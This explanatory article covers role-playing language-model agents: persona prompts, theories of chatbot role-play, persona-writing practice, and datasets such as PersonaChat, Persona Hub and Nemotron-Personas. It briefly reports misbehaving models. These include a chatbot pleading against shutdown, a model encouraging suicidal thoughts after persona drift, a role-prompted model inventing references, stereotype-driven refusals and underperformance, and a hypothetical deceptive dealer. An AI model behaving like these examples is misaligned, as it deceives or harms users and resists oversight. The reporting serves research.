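# Role-playing language-model agents: building personas, generating training data and testing other models

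## What a role-playing agent is and what it is used for

A role-playing agent is a language model set up to speak and act as a particular person, character or member of an occupation, for a single reply or a whole conversation. The role may be Hermione Granger, a mathematician or an impatient airline customer. The description of the role is called the persona, and it can range from a job title to a profile with hundreds of attributes. Companies use these agents as game characters, tutors and companions. Researchers use them to write training data for other models and to replace human participants in surveys and tests. In most of these uses, the agent's value depends on how closely it resembles the person it plays.

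### How a persona changes what a model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability, *P*(next token | all tokens so far), to every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. To produce a reply, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model learns the probabilities in pre-training by predicting the next token across a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Much of that text concerns people, and predicting it well requires some representation of what people know and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible next sentence depends on both characters' motives.

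A base model, which has only been through pre-training, has no fixed character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes two steps that turn it into a chatbot. First, a program alternates the user's text with the model's. Second, the program puts a hidden passage before the conversation, written rather like the opening of a play, which introduces a dialogue, describes the chatbot's part and gives a few sample exchanges. After the user's first line, the most probable continuation is the kind of reply the described character would give.

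Developers now train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the replies in example conversations more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, human raters or another model score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Together, these methods produce the familiar helpful assistant. The hidden passage is now the system message, which the model receives before a conversation starts and which sets its role and rules.

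A persona prompt is a persona written in the system message. It doesn't change the model's weights, only the text the model continues, which shifts the probabilities of everything that follows. A persona prompt can be as short as "You are a mathematician." Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote much fuller ones for ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras, giving each an identity, a period, a way of speaking and limits on what they could know, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* A model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA and readily asserts that species change through natural selection.

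In tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, a prompt of this kind was enough to fix who the model claimed to be, but it fixed the character's outlook much less firmly. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and used a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. When the questions were about name, birthplace, era and the like, the judge rated every answer as in character. On open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the same prompts averaged only 59 out of 100. Supervised fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona raised that score to 87.

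The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning may need new data and another round of training for each new persona. A prompt can introduce a new persona immediately, though a long prompt uses up some of the limited text that a model can take in.

### Chatbot speech as role-play

Shanahan and colleagues hold that role-play is the best description of what any chatbot does when it talks, even one without an assigned character. They start from the problem that words like "believes" and "wants" make a chatbot sound more human than it is, but prose that avoids them soon becomes unreadable. They therefore attribute the beliefs and wants to a character that the system plays. On this view, a chatbot that pleads not to be switched off is playing someone with an instinct for survival, a type common in its training text. They see no second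 speaker behind the character with an agenda of its own.

Shanahan and colleagues then qualify the theatrical comparison. An actor studies one part in advance, whereas a language model produces a distribution over continuations, and many different characters usually fit the conversation so far. They call this a "superposition of simulacra" and illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. Similarly, a brief persona description leaves most of the character open, and the conversation fills in the rest. A user can therefore steer the agent into a part that its designer never intended, sometimes without meaning to.

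The account also helps testers distinguish kinds of false statement by how the model's answers vary. If a chatbot is making something up, its answers will vary widely when the user regenerates them. If its weights hold outdated information, the answers will stay much the same. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final will keep naming France as champions. A model that plays a deceiver may answer just as consistently within one conversation, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a dishonest car dealer who misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage. A tester can expose the deception by playing both buyers in separate conversations.

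This account describes the base model. Shanahan and colleagues call the effect of fine-tuning on their picture "unclear", but nearly every chatbot that people use has been fine-tuned. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, extend the picture to fine-tuned models. In their view, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

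In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open-weight models to play 275 roles, recorded the models' internal activations, and looked for the main direction along which the roles differed. In all three models, it ran from roles like bard and ghost at one end to consultant and reviewer at the other, with the default Assistant close to the consultant end. They could also examine the base version of one model, where they found nearly the same direction. The Assistant therefore seems to be one position in a space of characters that existed before the model was trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues also conclude that this training ties a model only loosely to that position.

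Other results fit less well with the idea that the model is only playing a part. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and estimate whether it represents a statement as true. On a scale from 0 for typical falsehoods to 1 for typical truths, fine-tuning on a historical persona raised the score of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, which suggests the model was acting. A deeper method, which trains the model on a written constitution for the character and on the character's descriptions of itself, raised the score by 0.12. The resulting model also stood by the false claims in 62% of challenges, compared with 14% after ordinary fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text. Even so, whether a model is playing a part or has changed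 seems to depend on how it was trained.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user* message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user posed a harmless probability problem or asked for help poisoning a water supply. The model continued the message with the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically split about evenly. The Assistant's preferences had shaped text that was supposed to come from the user. Marks and colleagues do not claim to know whether some agency lies outside the Assistant character, and they describe views ranging from a neutral simulation engine to an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask.

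Philosophers disagree about how to describe this role play. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, doubt that current evidence can settle the question, because a system that plays a deceiver well behaves much like one that deceives, and because role-play theories often make vague predictions. They also note that Shanahan has since allowed that some chatbots may be best understood as having intentions. The difference can be small in practice, since an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a character.

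*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) distinguishes the role-play that a particular situation induces from the standing role-play of the trained Assistant. An agent with a persona prompt usually involves both, since the assigned character is layered over the Assistant, which can show through. Lu and colleagues found that models prompted to play roles such as lawyer or researcher would typically take on the job but still introduce themselves as a language model. The same tendency is a handicap for an agent that is supposed to pass for a member of the public.

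### Kinds of persona

Chen and colleagues divide personas into three kinds. A demographic persona represents a group, such as an occupation, an ethnic group or a personality type. It needs little description because the model fills in the rest from what Chen and colleagues call "statistical stereotypes" in its training data, but this can also bring out biased or toxic replies. A character persona represents a well-known individual, real or fictional. Builders take the facts from encyclopedias, novels and scripts, and often add sample dialogue to convey the voice. Builders create an individualized persona, such as a digital clone, from one person's records and update it as new ones arrive. The kinds can overlap. An agent that tutors a student as Socrates plays both an ancient Greek philosopher and a known figure, and over time it also develops a version of Socrates specific to that student.

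The three kinds of persona are judged against different things. A reader can compare a fictional character with the book, and a friend can compare a clone with the person it copies. A demographic persona has no single original, so the fair comparison is with the spread of answers a real group would give, and that requires more than one agent.

A second distinction is whether the persona belongs to the model or to the user. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls the first "role-playing" and the second "personalization". A tutor that speaks as Socrates is role-playing, and if it also picks easier examples because its student is twelve, it is personalizing too. The individualized personas of Chen and colleagues fall into both categories, since they include clones that imitate a person and assistants that serve one. Tseng and colleagues also count model judges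 as role-players, because the usual prompt casts the model as an impartial judge.

### PersonaChat

The practice of giving a conversational model a short written profile goes back to a dataset from before the current generation of chatbots. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, wanted to fix a defect of the chit-chat models of the time, which had learned from thousands of speakers at once and so had no consistent personality. They hired crowdworkers to write 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. One of them, reworded, runs:

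> Fantasy video games take up a lot of my time. I studied computing. My mum is a doctor. I get shy around people. I make model spaceships.

Zhang and colleagues then paired workers at random, gave each a persona from the pool, and asked them to chat and get to know each other. The resulting dataset, PersonaChat, contains 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances. Because the personas were assigned at random, the workers were also playing a role.

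A separate group of workers rewrote every profile to avoid the original wording, so "I like basketball" might become a remark about being a fan of Michael Jordan. In one test, a model had to pick the real next reply from twenty candidates. One of the better models succeeded 32% of the time without a profile, 51% with the speaker's original profile and 35% with the rewritten one, which means most of the original profile's benefit came from matching words.

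Human ratings were mixed as well. Crowdworkers chatted with the strongest type of model, with and without a profile, and scored it from 1 to 5. The profile raised consistency slightly, from 3.36 to 3.44, and lowered engagingness from 3.88 to 3.50, though individual ratings varied widely. Its clearest effect was on how well workers could recognize the persona. When asked which of two profiles their partner had, they chose correctly 81% of the time if the model had a profile and 59% if it had none. For human partners, the figure was 95%.

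### Three jobs

The most visible use of role-playing agents is playing characters for people. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) lists game characters, virtual presenters, tutors and companions among the applications. Users want immersion, and the common complaint is that a character's personality drifts or loses coherence in long conversations. Fidelity to a real person matters less when the character is invented.

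The second use of role-playing agents is producing training data. Sturgeon and colleagues needed in-character answers for their fine-tuning, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 write them in the role of each historical figure. Larger projects, such as CAMEL and Persona Hub, vary the roles to vary the data. In CAMEL, two agents work through a task in conversation, while Persona Hub is a very large dataset of personas. The agents in such projects have to differ from one another, and any mistakes they make in role end up in the data.

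Agents can also act as simulated users, taking the human side of a conversation so that researchers can observe the target model (the system under test) without recruiting people. Lu and colleagues had a simulated user in emotional distress talk to Llama 3.3 70B, which drifted from its Assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A more routine use is in benchmarks for customer-service assistants.

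A synthetic respondent is an agent that answers survey questions in a person's place. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) describes agents with an age, sex, education and income sampled to match the participants of earlier human studies. The agents fill in standard questionnaires and choose what to do in short scenarios. In one scenario, each agent accepts or declines an invitation to a survey, and some agents' invitations add a detailed promise of confidentiality. The researchers then pool the agents' answers and compare the pooled results against the original human studies.

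## Writing a persona for a single agent

Most persona prompts start as one line that names an occupation. Suppose a company wants a simulated customer to train call-center staff, and the first draft reads "You are a plumber." An agent with that prompt will talk convincingly about plumbing. But the prompt doesn't specify why the customer is calling, what would satisfy them or what they don't know, so the model fills each gap with whatever is most probable. To make the persona usable, the builder has to choose its attributes and length, decide what the character must not know, consider adding sample speech, and decide where to put facts that don't fit in the prompt.

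### Choosing the attributes

A good place to start is the decision the character will face. *Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou et al., 2026) studies profiles that lack the attributes such a decision depends on. It uses 300 questions from the first three seasons of *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office*, each asking a character to make a choice. In one, Mindy asks her old friend Rachel to be her maid of honor. Annotators saw the dialogue with the names removed, plus the character's age, gender and relationship to the person asking. They listed up to five missing attributes that would most influence the answer. For Rachel, these included how close she feels to Mindy, whether she likes weddings and whether she is shy in public.

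An agent that lacks those facts can accept or decline, and either reply will sound like a plausible young woman talking to a friend. The answer then reflects the model's defaults, and a reader cannot tell this from the transcript.

Of the attributes the annotators listed, 29% concerned personality, 25% relationships, 19% tastes and 14% beliefs. Biographical facts such as income made up only 6%, and the rest were goals and past experiences. When models were given the same task, only 5% of GPT-4.1's suggestions concerned relationships, while 40% of Llama 3.1 70B's were biographical. A builder who has a model draft the profile should therefore check that it covers the character's ties to the other people in the scene. The annotators' lists are only a rough guide, since on average just 59% of one annotator's attributes matched another's. Su and colleagues also leave to later work whether filling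 the gaps makes a simulation more faithful.

Irrelevant details in a persona can also lower accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with checkable answers, in subjects such as algebra and law, and added a name or a favorite color to the prompt. It compared each model's accuracy without a persona to its accuracy with whichever detail gave the lowest score. The difference was statistically significant in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. It was usually a drop, and the largest drops were close to 30 percentage points.

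Even relevant detail in a persona can lower a model's score. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* compared plain demographic personas with personas primed for the scenario. Priming raised GPT-4.1's average score by 7.4 points and lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's by 6.6. On attitude questions, the score of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning fell from 67.6 to 40.4 with priming. A builder therefore has to test both versions on the model that will play the part.

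The plumber might have to decide whether to wait for a late delivery or cancel the order. The useful attributes are then a promise to a client, a tight budget, a long history with the supplier and a short temper, and the persona can leave out details like a favorite color.

### How long to make it

The best length for a persona depends on its purpose. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert personas of three lengths on older models such as Qwen2.5-7B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest and 66.3% with the longest. Longer personas did better on tasks where the model's conduct mattered more than its recall. A long "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around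 a model's rules, from 53.2% to 70.9%, twice the gain from the shortest version.

A prompt of a couple of hundred words can be enough to create a convincing human character. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) describes Turing tests in which Jones and Bergen had an interrogator talk to GPT-4.5 and a person, then decide which was human. A 21-word prompt only told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, while a 187-word prompt specified a personality and a way of writing. With the longer prompt, interrogators took the model for the human in 75.5% of tests with online participants and 69.2% of tests at the University of California San Diego. With the shorter one, the figures were 42.1% and 27.7%. The prompts differed in content as well as length, so the improvement may come more from the instructions on style than from the extra words.

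Much longer profiles can be expensive. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested profiles of scientific professions with a median length of 2,549 words. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, each successful answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much with these profiles as with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." In tasks that took many turns, the program sent the whole profile again at every turn. Agents with the profile hit their time or token limit in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 for agents without it. Rich detail can also reduce variety when a builder needs many agents.

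### What the character must not know

A model can answer many questions that most characters shouldn't be able to, and a label such as "uneducated" does little to prevent this. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave personas levels of education from none to graduate school and checked whether accuracy rose with the stated level. It rose in 51% to 88% of tasks for the largest Llama and Gemma models, but the smaller models and every Qwen model mostly showed no reliable relationship. Each extra level of education added only 0.7 percentage points on average, so an "uneducated" character may still do well on a chemistry exam. A general instruction to match the persona's knowledge brought no consistent improvement.

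Specific limits on what a character knows are easier to follow and to test. The historical prompts by Sturgeon and colleagues stated what each figure could know, and their Darwin denied all knowledge of DNA. A persona can give a cutoff date, name unfamiliar subjects and explain how the character reacts when one comes up, perhaps by guessing or by asking what a word means. Private information about the other party, such as a refund limit, is best left out of the prompt so that the agent can't leak it.

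### Sample speech

A few lines in the character's voice can establish a rhythm and vocabulary that an adjective like "gruff" doesn't specify. They should also show what the character cares about, which models seem to convey less well than tone. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models professional roles and scored the results out of 100. GPT-5.4 received 91 for using a suitable register but 68 for reflecting the role's perspective and values. Llama 3.3 70B received 76 and 47. The register scores are rough, because human graders often disagreed with the model judge about them.

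The plumber's line "Nine years I've bought from you people" conveys a grievance as well as a voice, while a line full of plumbing slang would convey only the voice.

### Facts that don't fit in the prompt

Some characters have a history, such as the plumber's nine years of orders, that is too long to reasonably fit in a prompt. The usual solution is retrieval. The builder splits the records into short passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a message arrives, a program embeds it too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The program should also add new facts that the character states during the conversation to the stored passages, or the agent may later contradict them.

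The role prompt closest in meaning to a question isn't always the most relevant one. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, used similarity in meaning to choose among 38 expert role prompts for 1,140 questions. The closest match was often a neighboring specialty rather than the one the question called for. When a second model picked the role from a shortlist of close matches, the average answer score rose slightly, from 4.35 to 4.38 out of 5.

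The problem is likely to be worse for a character's memories. The question "Will you wait until Monday?" has little in common with a note about a client's new baby, but the answer may depend on that note. Su and colleagues propose that a model first work out which attributes the situation requires, then ask the user or another program for them. The few facts that affect every decision belong in the prompt permanently.

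### The finished example

With these choices made, "You are a plumber" might become:

> You are a self-employed plumber, 52, calling your supplier on a Thursday afternoon. The water heater due this morning has not come, and you promised a family with a new baby hot water by tomorrow night. Another firm can deliver in the morning for $180 more, which you can barely afford. You have bought from this supplier for nine years and would rather stay, but two late deliveries this spring have worn out your patience. You keep the order if they can deliver tomorrow and cancel it otherwise. You do not know the supplier's stock, its refund rules or the reason for the delay. You know water heaters well but know little about consumer law, so if the agent cites a rule, you ask what it means. You speak in short sentences and never swear. You might say "Nine years I've bought from you people" or "I don't need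 an apology. What day is it coming?"

The order history stays in the store until a trainee asks about it. The builder can then run the same call several times and check that the plumber cancels when the supplier can't deliver the next day. Long calls need a separate check, because an agent can lose its persona as a conversation goes on.

### How a role changes the work

Many personas are professional roles attached to a real task, as when a user asks for feedback "like a professor". Ji and colleagues measured how such roles affect the results. They searched two collections of real chatbot conversations, ShareGPT90K and WildChat, for users who assigned a role and then a substantial task. They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in the role, and discarded tasks that depended on the role. One task was to produce a framework and Python code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis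 in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. The second version of that request adds only the words "as a data scientist".

Both versions then received the same one to three constraints that a program could check, such as a ban on commas, a fixed number of sentences or an exact closing phrase. A simulated user continued each conversation for up to five turns. A model judge graded the answers against yes-or-no checklists written from the version without the role, and the share of items passed became a score from 1 to 5. "Expert depth" covers priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases, and "procedural fidelity" covers whether a plan, document or piece of code is complete enough to use.

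| Model | Met every constraint, without role → with role | Change in expert depth | Change in procedural fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | +0.99 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | +0.92 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | +0.98 | +0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 |
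| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 |

Strict instruction-following fell in every model, by 17 to 30 percentage points. This is the study's firmest result, because a program checked the answers, and the drop barely changed after adjusting for answer length.

The gains are less general than the abstract suggests. It reports better expert depth and procedural fidelity "across eight models", but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth and its procedural fidelity fell. The increase in depth for Llama 3.3 70B is too small to distinguish from chance. The other six models showed a clear gain in depth, but four of them are from the Qwen family.

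The main judge was also a Qwen model, so Ji and colleagues had judges from other companies regrade 200 pairs of Qwen3.5-397B's answers. All of them still scored the role higher on depth, though the advantage fell from 0.35 with the Qwen judge to 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. The gain in procedural fidelity was at least 0.49 with every judge. Longer answers explain part of both gains. Among Qwen answers of similar length, the average gain in depth was 0.46, about half the overall gain.

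Roles also gave models more opportunities to make things up. Without a role, one model refused to write a medical case study with references to images. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the case study and later added a journal reference and an approving doctor that nothing in the conversation supported. Across the study, however, the change in unsupported detail was small, varied between models and disappeared after adjustment for length. The judge did not look anything up, so some of the claims it counted as unsupported may be true.

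### Why a role can help and hurt at once

Both effects may have the same cause. A role makes the model more likely to write what such a professional would write, which reflects their habits as well as their knowledge. In the sepsis example, the data scientist's answer included a warning that the large volumes of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, while the answer without the role described a generic prediction pipeline.

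In another pair, a user asked for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and passed. As an "analyst", it added an introduction and explanatory notes containing four commas, so it failed. Ji and colleagues found that compliance fell most for constraints that apply throughout an answer, such as word limits and forbidden words. It fell less for titles and section labels, which a model can add without changing its prose.

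Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a persona strengthens behavior learned in fine-tuning, such as tone and formatting, but interferes with the recall of facts learned in pre-training. This fits their MMLU results but is harder to reconcile with the broken constraints. The two studies measured different things, though, since Hu and colleagues had a model judge score the general quality of a response instead of counting commas.

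How a builder induces a persona may also matter. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered five personality traits in small models by adjusting individual neurons instead of using a persona prompt. Accuracy on a standard instruction-following test rose by 11 to 15 points in all ten settings, while reasoning on a set of hard problems got worse in all ten. Since high and low extraversion both produced the gain, it probably has little to do with personality. Still, the gain suggests that the losses in role-play requests come from the wording of the role and the style it calls for.

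### Expert roles and factual accuracy

People often tell a model that it is an expert in the hope of getting more correct answers. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of open models. No role significantly improved accuracy over using no role. Choosing the best role for each question after the fact would have raised accuracy considerably, but methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than picking one at random. Roles do change what models write. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that the responses of seven models varied more across 162 personas than across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant".

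Later results are mixed. In tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, expert personas helped or made no significant difference in at least 78% of tasks for every model. On average, narrow labels that a model wrote for each question, such as "expert in Minoan civilization", brought a significant gain, while fixed labels such as "expert in history" did not.

Kassis tested the idea on a 2026 model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, using 4,488 questions from nine science benchmarks. The model scored 0.6 percentage points lower with a full profile of the matching profession than with "You are a helpful assistant" (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). A profile from an unrelated field did about as well as the matching one. On 60 bioinformatics problems that required tools, the profile lowered the solution rate from 56.7% to 46.7%, largely because agents ran out of time or tokens. Kassis works for K-Dense, which publishes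 the profiles, so the result goes against the author's commercial interest. The study covers only one model and tasks with definite answers.

An expert role is more useful for changing the kind of answer a model gives than for making it more accurate. With GPT-4o mini, Xiao and colleagues found that their best method of choosing a role raised scores for expertise depth from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, with little change in accuracy. Answers with the role were slightly better overall on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, but worse on requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation.

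### Identity, stereotypes and toxicity

Personas that specified an identity had more serious side effects in early tests. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to speak exactly like each of 90 personas and had it write about 123 subjects, including races and genders. Its output was up to six times as toxic as the default, depending on the persona.

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested how personas affect reasoning by assigning 19 identities to four models and giving them 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and programming. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 denied that disability affects mathematical ability, but its score was 33% lower when it played a physically disabled person than when it played an able-bodied one. In 58% of its errors as a physically disabled person, it declined to answer, often citing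 the disability. Its accuracy on college chemistry fell by 69% when it played a religious person. GPT-4 Turbo was the least affected model, but 42% of the identities still lowered its score on at least one set of questions. Telling GPT-3.5 to avoid stereotypes had little or no effect.

The wording of the prompts may explain some of this. One prompt told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which encourages it to guess what such a person can't do. Gupta and colleagues reply that none of the 19 identities justifies a lower score. Their results are another reason to state a character's limits, since a model that has to infer them may fall back on stereotypes.

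Newer models show smaller effects in some tests, though none of these tests repeats the 2023 experiments. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) asked six models for jokes, with and without the persona of one of 50 comedians. The personas raised the share of toxic jokes from 70.9% to 75.8% according to a classifier, and from 34.6% to 39.3% according to a model judge. The increase was about five points on both measures, although the classifier rated about twice as many jokes toxic as the judge did.

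*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. Personas that specified certain races, genders or religions changed how often false refusals occurred, though the choice of model and task mattered more. Newer model families mostly refused less, but newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more.

Bias can also come from the persona itself if a model writes it. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) analyzed 120,000 personas invented by 12 models and found persistent patterns, such as links between sexual orientation and particular occupations. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 Mini were among the most biased, while the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o were among the least. Asking the models for less biased personas did little to reduce the bias.

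## Building a dataset of personas

A persona like the plumber's covers one kind of call. The supplier may want five hundred callers who differ in age, trade, budget and temper, and a company that generates training data may want millions. Simply asking a model to invent them produces too little variety. According to NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, a model that writes 10,000 customer queries without outside material will produce variations on the same handful of people. Builders therefore draw on web text, population statistics, or particular people's writing and answers to questions.

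### Mining personas from web text

*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes Persona Hub, which they built at Tencent to make generated training data more varied. A model given the prompt "Create a math problem" many times will repeat itself. Earlier methods varied the prompt with existing examples or a list of topics, but examples run out and nobody can list every topic. Adding a persona to almost any prompt changes the result. For example, a moving company driver leads to a math problem about fuel for three deliveries, and a chemist leads to one about a reaction rate.

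The first step is to give a model a piece of web text and ask who is likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A passage about attention functions yields a machine learning researcher who works on neural network architectures, and a guideline on injections for children yields a pediatric nurse. More detailed text produces a more detailed persona. Ge and colleagues ran this step on RedPajama v2, a public collection of web text.

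Some people, such as small children, beggars and film crews, rarely appear as the readers or writers of web pages. To add them, the model takes an existing persona and names people close to that person. For the pediatric nurse, it names a child with a chronic illness, a colleague who supports families and a drug company's sales representative. Ge and colleagues repeated this for six rounds, a number they took from the theory that six acquaintances connect any two people.

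They then removed duplicates in two passes. The first used MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many words two descriptions share:

*J*(A, B) = (number of words in both) / (number of words in either)

The program dropped one of the two descriptions when this figure reached 0.9. This limit is lenient, since two ten-word descriptions that differ in a single word share 9 of 11 distinct words, or 0.82, and would both stay. The second pass used embeddings to compare meaning and dropped descriptions whose similarity was above 0.9. After a further filter removed poor-quality descriptions, 1,015,863,523 personas remained. A user who needs fewer but more varied personas can set a stricter limit, such as 0.5.

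Ge and colleagues first released 200,000 of the personas, along with 175,000 generated samples, such as math problems, user requests and game characters. In February 2025 they added 370 million expert personas. They warn that anyone who used a billion personas to prompt a leading model could copy much of the knowledge stored in it.

### The training experiment

To test the method, Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write one math problem for each of 1.09 million personas and had GPT-4o solve the problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1.07 million of the problems and kept the rest for testing. The fine-tuned model scored 64.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

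This was a striking result for a small model in mid-2024. Qwen's own chat version of the same model scored 49.6%, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.5%, and GPT-4o had the highest score in the comparison, 76.6%. Current models are far ahead of all of these.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the personas contributed, because Ge and colleagues did not train a second model on a million problems written without them. The solutions came from a much stronger model, and training on them could have raised the score wherever the problems came from.

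Ge and colleagues did have two mathematics experts check 200 of the harder problems. The experts found 7 invalid, for instance because the conditions conflicted. In another test, Ge and colleagues generated problems from pairs of personas with a similarity of about 0.9. Most of the resulting pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75, so even near-duplicate personas produced fairly different problems. The problems were more alike when the prompt also fixed the topic.

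### Why correct totals can produce impossible people

This procedure doesn't ensure that nurses or farmers are as common in Persona Hub as in a real country. That is acceptable for math problems but not for a simulated population. A builder who needs real proportions can start from official statistics, which often give separate totals for each attribute, such as the number of people in each age group or the number who are married. The totals for each attribute describe its marginal distribution. A joint distribution gives the share of people with each combination of values, such as being married and over 65.

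Suppose a town has 1,000 people, of whom 200 are under 15 and 500 are married. A program that draws the two attributes separately gives every persona a 20% chance of being a child and a 50% chance of being married. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so 1,000 personas will include about 100 married children.

| | Married: town | Married: personas | Unmarried: town | Unmarried: personas | Total in both |
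|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 15 and over | 500 | 400 | 300 | 400 | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The totals for age and marriage match the town exactly, so a check of one attribute at a time won't reveal the error. To prevent it, the program can draw age first and then draw marital status from the figures for that age:

*P*(age, status) = *P*(age) × *P*(status | age)

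A child's chance of being married is now 0, and an adult's is 500/800, or 62.5%. The overall share of married people is still 50% (0.8 × 62.5%).

Each attribute added to a persona is another chance for a contradiction. NVIDIA gives the example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years and lives alone in Singapore.

### Nemotron-Personas

NVIDIA's own datasets combine sampling from statistics with text written by a model. The procedure has four stages:

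1. A program draws scores for five personality traits, such as openness and extraversion. It turns each score into one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and a matching sentence about how such a person behaves.
2. A statistical model fitted to census and other public data draws age, sex, education, marital status, occupation and location so that they vary together as they do in the population.
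3. A language model reads the profile and writes a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies.
4. A second call to a language model turns everything into short descriptions of the person at work, on vacation, in the kitchen and so on.

The statistics therefore control only the skeleton of each person. A language model supplies the rest, and it can add biases of its own.

The skeleton is also a simplification. The card for the extended US edition, NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), acknowledges that occupation in the dataset does not depend on ZIP code once education, age and sex are fixed. A persona in Kansas is just as likely to be a commercial fisher as one of the same age, sex and education on the coast of Alaska. The dataset covers only adults, and it has no figures for gender separate from sex because the Census Bureau doesn't publish comprehensive ones.

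NVIDIA's persona datasets count several personas for each invented person. The release note, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025), announces "6 million fully synthetic American personas", but the collection page, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas*, lists 1 million rows for the same dataset. The page for the Japanese edition, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan*, explains that there are 1 million records with six personas each. The US dataset thus contains 1 million invented people, each described six times. The extended edition has nine descriptions per person and so counts 9 million personas, although its card also gives the figure as 6 million.

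Similarly, the 53 million personas that NVIDIA counts across seven countries come from about 8.1 million records. The newer Belgian dataset doesn't follow this pattern, as it has 1.2 million rows but only 300,000 personas. Researchers drawing synthetic respondents from these datasets should sample people rather than descriptions, or the same person may answer several times.

### Persona 8B and its dependency graph

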